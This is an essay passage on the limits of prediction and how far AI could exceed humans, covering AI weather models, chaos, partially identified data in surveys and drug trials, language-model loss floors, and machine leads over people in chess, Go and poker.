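The strongest challenge to the two-week limit comes from a machine-learning model. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, first posted as *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran 732 forecasts, two starting on each day of 2020, from the best available estimates of the atmosphere's state. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, and repeated this many times.

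The improved starting states cut the average squared error at ten days by 86%. All 732 forecasts improved by at least 77%. Vonich and Hakim then fitted 61 of the cases to 32 days of weather instead of 14. These forecasts had detectable skill until day 33 and met a common standard for useful skill until day 27.5.

These are large effects, but the method uses knowledge of the future. Nearly all of the 33 days fall within the 32 days of weather that Vonich and Hakim used to choose the starting states. When they used only 14 days, the errors after day 14 grew at the usual rate and the advantage disappeared near day 30, roughly as one would expect from an ordinary forecast made on day 14.

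Some of the improvement came from correcting GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. They also found no general correction that forecasters could apply in advance. Adding the average of all the changes to each starting state reduced the error by 1% to 2%.

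Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that nobody knows how to find these starting states in real time. But they claim that such states exist, which would be surprising if tiny errors really did ruin every forecast within two weeks. They suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather systems. The changes they made were no larger than typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere, which gives this idea some support.

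The main objection is that AI models may understate how fast tiny errors grow. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that small initial differences grew only slowly in Pangu-Weather. They later tested six AI models, including GraphCast, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, the forecast horizon kept growing as the initial error shrank, as if forecasts could extend indefinitely. In others, errors grew fast early on, but this growth came from numerical noise, which disappeared in two models when they were run on a different kind of processor. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found that newer models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts also struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small-scale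 errors.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute the problem to training data that leave out small and fast processes. They trained 12 networks of the same design on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast those variables well but missed the butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data showed something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that advances one hour at a time.

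A model can forecast well because it leaves out the processes that make errors grow rapidly and instead learns their average effect on large weather systems. GraphCast's forecasts are therefore poor evidence of how fast errors grow in the real atmosphere. But the conventional models that support the two-week limit also have known faults, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn against assuming that an AI model is wrong wherever it disagrees with a conventional one.

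The dispute over the limit of weather prediction matters less for the size of AI's lead than it might seem. Good forecasts now reach about nine or ten days. A perfect forecaster could predict about one and a half times as far ahead if the limit is two weeks, or about three times as far if it is a month.

### What AI has added to weather forecasts

AI has already improved weather forecasts considerably. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2025) began running an AI model alongside its conventional one. The AI model is up to 20% better on many measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. In July the centre added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather (ECMWF, 2025).

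Google released its latest weather model, *WeatherNext 3*, in September 2026. Earlier AI models started from a processed estimate of the atmosphere, but *WeatherNext 3* also uses recent satellite images directly, which lets it start a new forecast every hour. It set a new accuracy record for medium-range forecasting. The advance came partly from better information, as one would expect if forecasts are still some way from the limit of their accuracy.

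Hurricane forecasts have also improved. According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's model gives forecasters about one extra day, so its three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. A day can make a big difference to a city that has to evacuate, but it is a small gain compared with the increase in speed. Chen and colleagues note that AI weather models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional ones.

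The models have weaknesses that have little to do with chaos. Researchers at the University at Albany tested an earlier version of Google's cyclone model on storms from June 2022 to May 2026. *AIの台風予報は、どこまで頼りになるか* (中村, 2026) reports that the model's average error in wind speed up to five days ahead was smaller than that of the US weather agency's hurricane model. But it tended to underestimate how strong storms would become, especially when they strengthened rapidly. It was also overconfident, with actual wind speeds falling outside its predicted range more often than they should have. Forecasters can partly correct for such errors once they know about them, so this uncertainty is reducible.

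### Does complexity limit intelligence itself?

Neil Lawrence concludes from the limits of prediction that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be, since intelligent decisions depend on predictions. He argues that uncertainty builds up in any forecast until the future can't be computed, and that more computing power doesn't help beyond that point. Simulating the world more exactly takes exponentially more computation, and simplifying the simulation introduces errors that accumulate.

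In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but argues that this doesn't mean humans are close to them. When people imagine how events might unfold, they can typically handle about three causes and six steps, while computer models can have thousands of variables. He adds that how predictable a subject is depends partly on who is studying it. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had good theories and instruments.

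One of Sotala's examples shows how a forecast can fail even without chaos. A professor predicted how Poland's economy would change after communism, using only inflation, unemployment and exchange rates. His predictions were fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected, probably because the government was reluctant to close unproductive factories. A forecaster who could keep track of more causes might have taken that reluctance into account.

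Lawrence's argument is more convincing for long-range history. Sotala quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Microscopic accidents decided the sex of those children, and nobody could have predicted the result decades earlier, however well they understood politics. We can infer little from this about forecasts of political events a few months ahead.

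An entrepreneur and a philosopher, Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, go much further and argue that machines can never match human intelligence. They reason as follows:

1. The only way to build such a machine is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. This requires a mathematical model that can predict how the nervous system behaves.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the nervous system is one.

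They compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine, and say that no machine will match even the general intelligence of a crow.

The argument is valid, but its premises are doubtful. Machines can do many things that brains do without emulating a brain. A chess program can beat the world champion without predicting what the champion's neurons will do. Landgrebe and Smith deny that this can work for general intelligence, but AI has kept gaining abilities in this way. In one chapter they argue that "conversation machines are doomed to fail", but language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject.

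The requirement for prediction is also too strong, because building something as capable as a brain doesn't require predicting what a particular brain will do next. A simulation can produce realistic storms without producing the storm that will hit Florida next month. If the brain uses chaos for something, such as varying its behaviour, a random number generator could probably do the same job. The atmosphere is a complex system too, yet forecasters can make useful predictions more than a week ahead.

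Heninger and Johnson note that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though it isn't clear whether the brain as a whole does. If it does, a faithful copy of someone's brain might have to include individual proteins or even atoms. That would make copying brains a much harder route to human-level AI, but other routes would still be open. They add that chaos might also stop a superintelligence from predicting, and so precisely controlling, what a person does over a long time.

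### Working around chaos

Chaos often leaves averages predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A physicist can't predict how long one pinball will stay between the disks, but can predict what share of a thousand balls will last five bounces. Heninger and Johnson agree, and think a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. But they note that some chaotic systems switch unpredictably between kinds of behaviour, which makes even their averages hard to forecast.

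A machine could also steer a chaotic system. Suppose it could measure the pinball's position to within a millimetre before each bounce and give the ball a small push. The error would grow to about 5 millimetres by the next disk, but the machine could then measure again and correct it, keeping the ball in play for a hundred bounces. To plan all hundred bounces without corrections, it would need an initial error below 10⁻⁷¹ metres, which is physically impossible.

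Chaos even helps with steering, because a small push can have a large effect later. Sometimes steering doesn't require detailed measurement. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from another, swings chaotically, but vibrating its support fast enough can hold it upright.

Steering a chaotic system works only while the controller can keep measuring and pushing it. If the controller loses contact, the system soon drifts off the planned course. Opponents can also push back, or make themselves hard to predict by choosing at random. For something as large as a hurricane, nobody has the means to push hard enough in the right places.

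Often the best approach is to avoid the chaos. AI Impacts notes that professional pinball players aim for ramps that score points and return the ball to the flippers, so they score highly without predicting how the ball would bounce among the bumpers.

People have travelled to the Moon and eradicated smallpox in the same chaotic world, with much less computing power than a superintelligence would have, so chaos alone doesn't seem to rule out superintelligence. Anyone arguing that AI can't go much further than people have would need to show that we have already found most of the regularities that make planning possible, while still allowing for the progress that people will presumably make without AI.

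Nobody has shown that human predictions in general are already close to the best possible. That may be true of particular tasks, such as predicting a coin toss, and weather forecasts seem able to reach days or weeks further ahead than they do now. But experts can badly misjudge how much improvement is still possible. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed that forecasters would search the records for a day almost identical to today and see what happened next. AI models learned general patterns instead, and about 40 years of records were enough.

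## How much can be worked out when facts are missing?

Weather forecasters already had forty years of records and needed a better method to learn from them. But sometimes nobody has recorded the facts that would answer a question, and even a perfect method may not help. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski discuss identification problems, in which a larger sample doesn't reduce the uncertainty. They doubt that AI is on course to handle these problems better than people do.

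### Two hundred people who didn't answer

Suppose a town asks all of its 1,000 adults whether they want a new swimming pool. Eight hundred answer, and 480 of them (60%) say yes. Nobody knows what the other 200 think. The true share in favour could be as low as 48%, if they all oppose the pool, or as high as 68%, if they all want it. Every share in between fits the answers equally well.

In general, if a share r of people answer and a share m of those say yes, the true share lies between

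r × m and r × m + (1 − r).

The width of this range is 1 − r, the share of people who didn't answer. Economists call this partial identification, because the data rule out some values but don't single one out. The number of people asked doesn't appear in the formula, so a country that asked a million people and got the same response rate would also get a range of 48% to 68%.

A superintelligence that had only these answers would get the same range. To narrow the range, it would need to learn or assume something about the 200. Suppose the town sends someone to knock on their doors. A hundred of them answer, and 40 of those want the pool. The true share must then be between 52% and 62%, so a majority wants the pool.

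If nobody knocks on doors, the town could assume that the 200 differ from the others by at most ten percentage points. Between 50% and 70% of the 200 would then say yes, and the true share would be between 58% and 62%. Many researchers go further and assume that the people who didn't answer are just like those who did, which gives exactly 60%. Under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", stronger assumptions give a more precise conclusion but less reason to believe it.

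The problem is much worse in election polls. In the United States, it is common for fewer than 2% of the people pollsters contact to respond. Dominitz and Manski discuss a poll from May 2024 in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump and the response rate was below 1.4%. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't respond, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

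Nobody believes it was 99.4%. Dominitz and Manski mention a study of 4,221 state-level polls from 1998 to 2014, which found a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points. So people who ignore pollsters don't usually vote very differently from those who respond, which is useful evidence if elections haven't changed much since then. A well-informed person can therefore reasonably believe much more than a set of data proves. An AI might do better than people here by knowing more about who avoids pollsters and why, but that knowledge would come from outside the poll.

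### The drug the patient didn't take

The town can at least go door to door to look for its missing facts, but in medicine some missing facts are impossible to observe. If a patient takes drug A this week, nobody can see what would have happened if that patient had taken drug B instead.

Say 500 patients take drug A and 70% of them recover, while another 500 take drug B and 50% recover. If all 1,000 had taken A, the 350 who recovered on it still would have, but the 500 who took B might all have recovered, or none of them. The recovery rate would therefore be between 35% and 85%. If everyone had taken B, it would be between 25% and 75%. So A could be better by as much as 60 percentage points or worse by as much as 40. A could be worse despite its higher observed recovery rate because doctors may have given it to the healthier patients.

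If a coin toss decides who gets which drug, the two groups differ only by chance, and the rates of 70% and 50% are good estimates for everyone. Dominitz and Manski point out that real trials rarely work this well, because some patients drop out or don't take the drug they were given.

Even a perfect trial that finds 70% of patients recover on drug A and 50% on drug B can't show how many patients would do worse on A. Drug A might help 20% of patients who wouldn't recover on B, and harm nobody. Or it might help 50% and harm another 30%, who would have recovered on B. Both possibilities give the same two recovery rates, so no mind, however intelligent, could tell from those rates alone which was true. A blood test that showed in advance who would respond to which drug might settle it, but someone would have to develop the test and spend time trying it on patients.

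Good reasoning can still help with the decision. For the patients whose doctors chose the drug, A could be up to 60 points better than B or 40 points worse. Giving everyone A risks a loss of 40 points compared with the better choice, and giving everyone B risks 60. But a hospital that gives A to 60% of its future patients and B to the rest would lose at most 24 points. If B is better by 40 points, the hospital loses 0.6 × 40 = 24 by giving 60% of patients A. If A is better by 60, it loses 0.4 × 60 = 24 by giving 40% of patients B. The hospital would also learn more about both drugs.

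This approach, called minimax regret, minimises the largest possible regret. Other people prefer to guard against the worst outcome, or to assign probabilities to the possibilities and maximise the average result. Dominitz and Manski say that decision theory doesn't show any of these rules to be the most intelligent. They accept that a different form of intelligence might one day find a clearly best rule that people can't yet imagine, much as nobody in the nineteenth century could have understood quantum mechanics. But they firmly believe that the current approach to machine learning won't find one.

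Dominitz and Manski's main evidence is how published machine-learning methods handle missing data. Most of these methods fill the gaps with invented values, assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. They found no method that instead gave the range of results possible given the missing data. They also worry that having thousands of variables makes researchers too confident in this assumption.

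This is a fair criticism of those methods, but weak evidence about what AI systems in general can do. A language model can read Manski's papers and use his formulas, and an AI agent can contact the people who didn't respond. Dominitz and Manski argue much more convincingly that no mind can get a single answer from data that fit several answers without adding an assumption.

### Three frames of a falling apple

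Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has nearly the opposite intuition. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people like Einstein are common. One night the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second. After about a month and a half, people have received about 4.2 million bits, which seem to form a grid. They spend ten years analysing it before the next grid arrives. Eventually they work out the physics of the universe that sent the message, then the psychology of the rather slow aliens who live there. The aliens never realise how much the humans have learned.

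Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might not prefer this theory to Newton's, but it would seriously consider it.

A blogger called titotal took up this claim in a 2023 investigation on LessWrong, and readers have argued about it ever since. Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and the apple starts falling at the first frame. It has fallen about 5 millimetres by the second frame and 22 millimetres by the third. Any three positions at equal intervals fit some constant acceleration, so you would need a fourth frame to show that the acceleration is constant.

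Telling the two theories of gravity apart is much harder. Over such a short fall, their predictions differ by less than a billionth of the distance, which is less than the width of an atom. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the video = odds before × (chance of these frames under Einstein's theory ÷ their chance under Newton's).

The two theories predict the same frames, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. If the superintelligence initially favours simple theories, it will favour Newton's, which needs fewer symbols, is easier to calculate with and doesn't need curved spacetime. A programmer who wanted to simulate an apple falling in a room would choose it for the same reasons.

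Yudkowsky claims only that the AI would be considering general relativity. He notes that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann had invented the necessary geometry before Einstein needed it. A mind that could go through every fairly simple mathematical theory would probably have general relativity on its list before it saw the video of the apple. In that case, the theory would have come from mathematics, and the video would have contributed very little.

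Yudkowsky also agrees that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from an observation. On average, one extra bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. That still leaves room to learn a great deal, since three uncompressed webcam frames can easily contain tens of millions of bits. Like Mowshowitz, he warns against assuming that a limit must be close to the human level. He is right, but nearly all of those bits describe things like the colour of the apple. The number of bits useful for a particular question may be zero, and he accepts that we learn nothing about it from the others.

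His own story shows how valuable new data can be. After a planet of geniuses has studied the first grid for ten years, two main theories of it survive. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in five dimensions, and the other as a kind of computer program called a cellular automaton. The first 128 bits of the second grid, one 32,768th of the whole, are enough to rule out the leading automaton theories.

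The efficient reasoner Yudkowsky imagines uses Solomonoff induction, which favours simpler explanations in the same way as AIXI. Dominitz and Manski reject this preference. They say that "simple" is vague and that they know of no serious reason to believe simpler hypotheses are more often true.

The preference has worked very well in physics. The same few laws seem to hold everywhere, so a bent blade of grass can be evidence about the orbits of planets. But no known law would let anyone derive 200 people's opinions about a swimming pool. Yudkowsky's intuition is therefore more plausible for the laws of nature than for particular facts about people, and a superintelligence would need both kinds of knowledge.

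### What Einstein had in 1911

Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more realistic test than the apple. He suggests training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Most of the necessary facts were available by 1911. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein had published special relativity in 1905. Precise experiments had shown that different materials fall at the same rate, and Riemann's geometry was more than fifty years old.

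In 1911 Einstein predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. With his finished theory he got about 1.7. Nobody had measured the bending between the two predictions, so the improvement came from better theory. When astronomers measured it during an eclipse in 1919, the results favoured the higher figure.

If an AI passed the test, it would show that a machine can make one of the greatest discoveries in physics from facts that people already had, but not that it could do so without them. Thousands of copies might make the discovery in days, while Einstein took years. Failure would be harder to interpret, because today's models learn from far more text than survives from before 1911. The developers would also have to keep out any later writing, since even a modern introduction to an old book could reveal the answer.

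People overlook useful facts in less famous cases too. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that medical papers on Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers turn cold and white, described thick blood and narrowed blood vessels. Other papers described how fish oil thins the blood and relaxes the vessels. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other, but by reading both, Swanson was able to suggest fish oil as a treatment. A small clinical trial later found that it helped some patients. There are probably many more connections like this, and an AI that has read most of the medical literature is much better placed to find them than any doctor.

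### Predicting how children's lives turn out

But a large collection of facts doesn't always contain the answer. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested this in the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results they published in 2020. They used a long-running study of American children born around 2000, which had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families. The variables came from interviews and tests between birth and age nine, and many entries were blank.

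A total of 160 teams used these data to predict six outcomes at age 15. These were the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family struggled to pay for basics, whether it was evicted, and whether the main carer lost a job or joined a training programme. The teams could see the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest. Many used complex machine-learning methods.

Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving everyone the average. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even at an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be if everyone were given the average. A simple model with four variables picked by an expert did nearly as well as the best entries.

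Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the teams did so badly, and published their findings in 2024. They divided the error into two parts. The first, irreducible error, can't be removed with the available data, because the survey left out something important, measured it badly, or ended before it happened. For example, no survey at age nine can record that a grandparent who helps with homework will die when the child is 14. The second, learning error, arises because a method hasn't found the best possible rule for using the data.

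Learning error could have been large in the Challenge. The teams had about six times as many variables as families whose outcomes they could see, which makes it very easy to mistake a coincidence for a pattern. A much better AI, or the same data on a million families, might therefore improve on their scores. But Lundberg and colleagues expect many life outcomes to remain hard to predict, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

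Larger datasets help with some outcomes. In 2023 Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues trained a model similar to a language model on Danish records of the jobs, incomes and health of millions of people. It was better than standard life tables at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. But death often follows years of illness that doctors have recorded, while an eviction may follow an argument that nobody wrote down, so we can't infer from the Danish result how much better anyone could have done in the Challenge.

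### A floor for predicting text

In language modelling, researchers can at least estimate the limit on performance. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and a model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the best possible loss is 0.673, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.693.

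Text has some randomness too, since even a perfect model can't know whether a writer will choose "big" or "large". In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The last two terms shrink as models and datasets grow, but the 1.69 stays the same. For the paper's best-known model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion adjustable values and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. A model with a thousand times as many values and tokens would need about a million times as much computation, and its loss would be about 1.72 according to the formula. The reducible part of the loss would fall by nearly nine tenths, but the total would fall by only 11%.

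Nobody has observed this floor, however, and the estimate depends heavily on how the curve is fitted to the data. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI reconstructed the same data, fitted them again and got a floor of 1.82. That is 0.13 higher than the earlier estimate, a difference equal to about half the improvement that had seemed possible for Chinchilla.

People are much further from the floor than machines are. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that humans were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. The models' lead hardly mattered for most practical purposes, since they couldn't hold a sensible conversation for long and were far behind people at nearly everything else.

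### How fast the loss is falling

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives the loss of the company's models on some of its own computer code, which it had kept out of their training. The model behind the original ChatGPT, GPT-3.5, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 then began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of probability, the typical chance that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. (These losses can't be compared with Chinchilla's, because the text is different.)

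Most of the improvement is recent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures for 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At that rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to zero in less than five years. That can't happen unless OpenAI's programmers become completely predictable, so the decline has to slow at some point.

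The acceleration has several possible causes. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. OpenAI attributes the jump mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work. If they are right, some of the recent speed comes from catching up and may not last.

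The measurements could also be misleading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small amount of code and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. He also relays, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Microsoft has since tested its own model on the same code and got 0.819, close to the result for one of OpenAI's recent models. This makes the recent values more credible, but it can't confirm the trend.

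The figures show how easily people can mistake a plateau in the loss for its floor. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Someone looking at the curve at the end of 2025 could reasonably have concluded that little was left to learn from code, but they would have been proved wrong within a year. OpenAI says it still doesn't know where the floor is.

Loss also fails to measure much of what makes a model useful. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write working code. The Chinese technology site IT之家 lists some of his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Anthropic's capability score is its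 version of an index that combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text about equally well, but o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower. So a model can become much more capable without getting noticeably closer to the floor, by making better use of what it has already learned.

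Near the floor, a tiny reduction in loss may also require a large gain in ability. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a difficult calculation, and a model improves from assigning the right result a 1% probability to assigning it 100%. Its average loss falls by ln(100)/1,000, or less than 0.005. This drop would be almost invisible on a graph, even though the model has gone from guessing to solving the problem. OpenAI similarly expects progress on loss to appear to slow near the floor while each small reduction brings a larger increase in intelligence.

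### More context lowers the floor

The floor also depends on how much information the model has. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated how predictable English is, partly by asking people to guess texts one letter at a time. Someone who knows only how common each letter is faces about 4 bits of uncertainty per letter. Shannon estimated that an ideal predictor who can see the previous 100 letters faces between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. The extra context removes most of the apparent randomness in the same text.

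Extra context can't raise the lowest average loss an ideal predictor can reach, because the predictor can ignore anything useless. Sometimes a little context lowers it a lot. If a letter begins with "Dear" and any of a thousand names is equally likely to follow, the lowest possible average loss on the name is ln(1,000), or about 6.9. A model that is also given the letter being answered may assign 99% probability to one name, and its loss is then about 0.01 if that name is correct. The next line of a program may likewise depend on what two engineers agreed over lunch. A model given only the code can't reliably predict that line, but one that is also given their notes might.

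An AI with more records could therefore go far beyond a limit that holds for everyone else, without reasoning any better. In the swimming pool example, suppose that 150 of the 200 people who didn't answer had signed a petition for a pool the month before. Anyone who finds the petition and assumes the signers haven't changed their minds can put the true share between 63% and 68%.

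## How far have machines passed people in games and mathematics?

Games and mathematics are good places to look for headroom above human performance, though the amount varies a lot from one task to the next. A forecaster who finds the right petition can beat a better thinker who never sees it. This can't happen in chess, since both players see the whole board, and mathematicians can all start from the same axioms. So a machine that beats people at chess, or proves what they couldn't, has mostly done so by reasoning better or trying longer.

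### From tic-tac-toe to chess

Machines cannot outplay a competent person at tic-tac-toe, and they had very little room to outplay the best people at draughts, or checkers. Marion Tinsley, probably the best human player ever, lost only a handful of games in 45 years. In 1992 he played Chinook, a program by Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta, and won four games, lost two and drew 33. In 2007 Schaeffer's team proved that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. So even a perfect player could have beaten Tinsley only when he made one of his rare mistakes.

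By 2018, chess programs, or engines, were already far stronger than any human player. That year, Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana, the two best players in the world, drew all twelve classical games of their world championship match. From those results alone, a spectator could have wrongly concluded that the two had almost reached the limit of how well chess can be played.

Elo ratings give a rough idea of how much stronger. After each game, a player's rating changes by

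K × (actual score − expected score),

where K is 10 for top players. Someone with a 400-point lead has an expected score of about 0.91, so a win adds only 0.9 points and a loss costs 9.1. The rating stops drifting once the player's results match the predictions. Carlsen's peak of 2,882 is the highest any person has reached. In 2025, rating lists for engines had Stockfish, a free program, at about 3,650. By the Elo formula, a lead of 768 points gives an expected score of 0.988. Carlsen would score a little over one point in a hundred games.

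That figure is shaky, because engines' ratings come almost entirely from games against other engines. Matches against people are better evidence, but most are old. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. In 2005 a machine called Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten, by 5½ to ½. A year later the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost by 4 to 2 to Deep Fritz, which ran on an ordinary computer. After that there was little point in playing on equal terms, and people began to ask for a head start.

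According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put top players back ahead when chess engines first overtook them. Top players now need about 2.4 pawns. In 2016 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world, drew three games and lost one against the engine Komodo, with various head starts. Developers have since trained versions of another engine, Leela, to play without one of their knights, which is worth about three pawns. These versions have beaten grandmasters in fast games. People blunder more when they are short of time, so engines can't give away as much in slow games and still win.

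### How far engines are from perfect chess

The handicap sets a minimum on how much better than humans a player can be. If an engine can give a grandmaster 2.4 pawns and still do as well as the grandmaster, the grandmaster's mistakes must lose at least 2.4 pawns more than the engine's. A perfect player would make no mistakes, so its lead would be at least as large if it were as good as the engine at setting traps. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that the third pawn is taking somewhat longer than the first two did, but thinks it's too soon to say that the lead is levelling off. He also asked Anthropic's model Fable, which put the limit at three to five pawns but couldn't explain why in a way he understood. He then uses the chess handicap as one way to guess how much better than humans a forecaster could be.

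Researchers have worked out the result of perfect play from every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, of which there are more than 400 trillion. In one of them, the stronger side needs 549 moves to force checkmate against the best defence, a win that no grandmaster could find.

For a full game, which starts with 32 pieces, the evidence is indirect. When two top engines start from the normal position and have plenty of time, they nearly always draw, so organisers of engine tournaments use lopsided openings to produce wins. If a perfect player beat Stockfish in one game out of 20 and drew the rest, its expected score would be 0.525, a lead of only 17 Elo points. The best engines' results may therefore be very close to the best possible, at least from the normal starting position.

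Carlsen and Caruana's twelve draws are a reason to be cautious about inferring near-perfect play from draws, since two players who share a weakness may never exploit it in each other. The evidence for near-perfect play by engines is stronger, though not proof, because giving one engine much more time to think rarely turns the draws into wins.

Go engines turned out to have the same kind of weakness. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to exploit KataGo, one of the best Go engines and far stronger than any human. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat the program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, learned to do this himself and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. Despite its lead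 over people, KataGo played these positions far from perfectly.

### A lead that takes 160,000 hands to see

Chess has no dice and no hidden pieces, so a large lead shows up within a few games. Luck can make the same lead hard to see. Imagine a chess league that decides four games in five by tossing a coin. A player with a 400-point lead still scores 0.91 in the remaining games, but the overall expected score is

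0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.91 = 0.58.

On the Elo scale, that looks like a lead of 57 points. The player is just as good as before.

Poker players see only some of the cards, and good play often loses to a lucky draw. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals for 20 days. It won an average of 0.147 big blinds a hand. The big blind is a forced bet used as the unit of stakes. The organisers dealt each set of cards twice, with the program and the humans swapping sides, so that neither could win just by getting better cards.

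Two years later Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus, which plays six-player poker. They used a statistical method that estimates how much of each result came from luck and subtracts it.

| Match | Hands | Program's lead in big blinds per hand | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus against four professionals, one at a time | 120,000 | 0.147 | about 0.04 |
| Pluribus against five professionals | 10,000 | 0.048 | 0.025 |
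| Five copies of Pluribus against one professional | 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.015 |

The standard error is how far luck typically moves the measured lead from the true one. Researchers often want a lead of at least two standard errors before they believe it. Libratus's lead was more than three standard errors, but Pluribus's lead over the five professionals was just under two, even after the correction for luck.

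The arithmetic explains why poker needs so many hands. If results vary by about σ = 10 big blinds per hand, the standard error after n hands is σ/√n. For a true edge of 0.05 big blinds to equal two standard errors, we need

n = (2 × 10 / 0.05)² = 400² = 160,000 hands.

A casino table deals about 30 hands an hour, so 160,000 hands would take more than two and a half years of full-time play. Even then, a player with this edge has only a 50% chance of showing a lead of two standard errors, because luck pushes the measured lead below the true one half the time. To be about 98% sure of showing that lead, the player needs four times as many hands, or 640,000. After 10,000 hands without any correction, the standard error would be 0.1 big blinds, twice the size of the edge.

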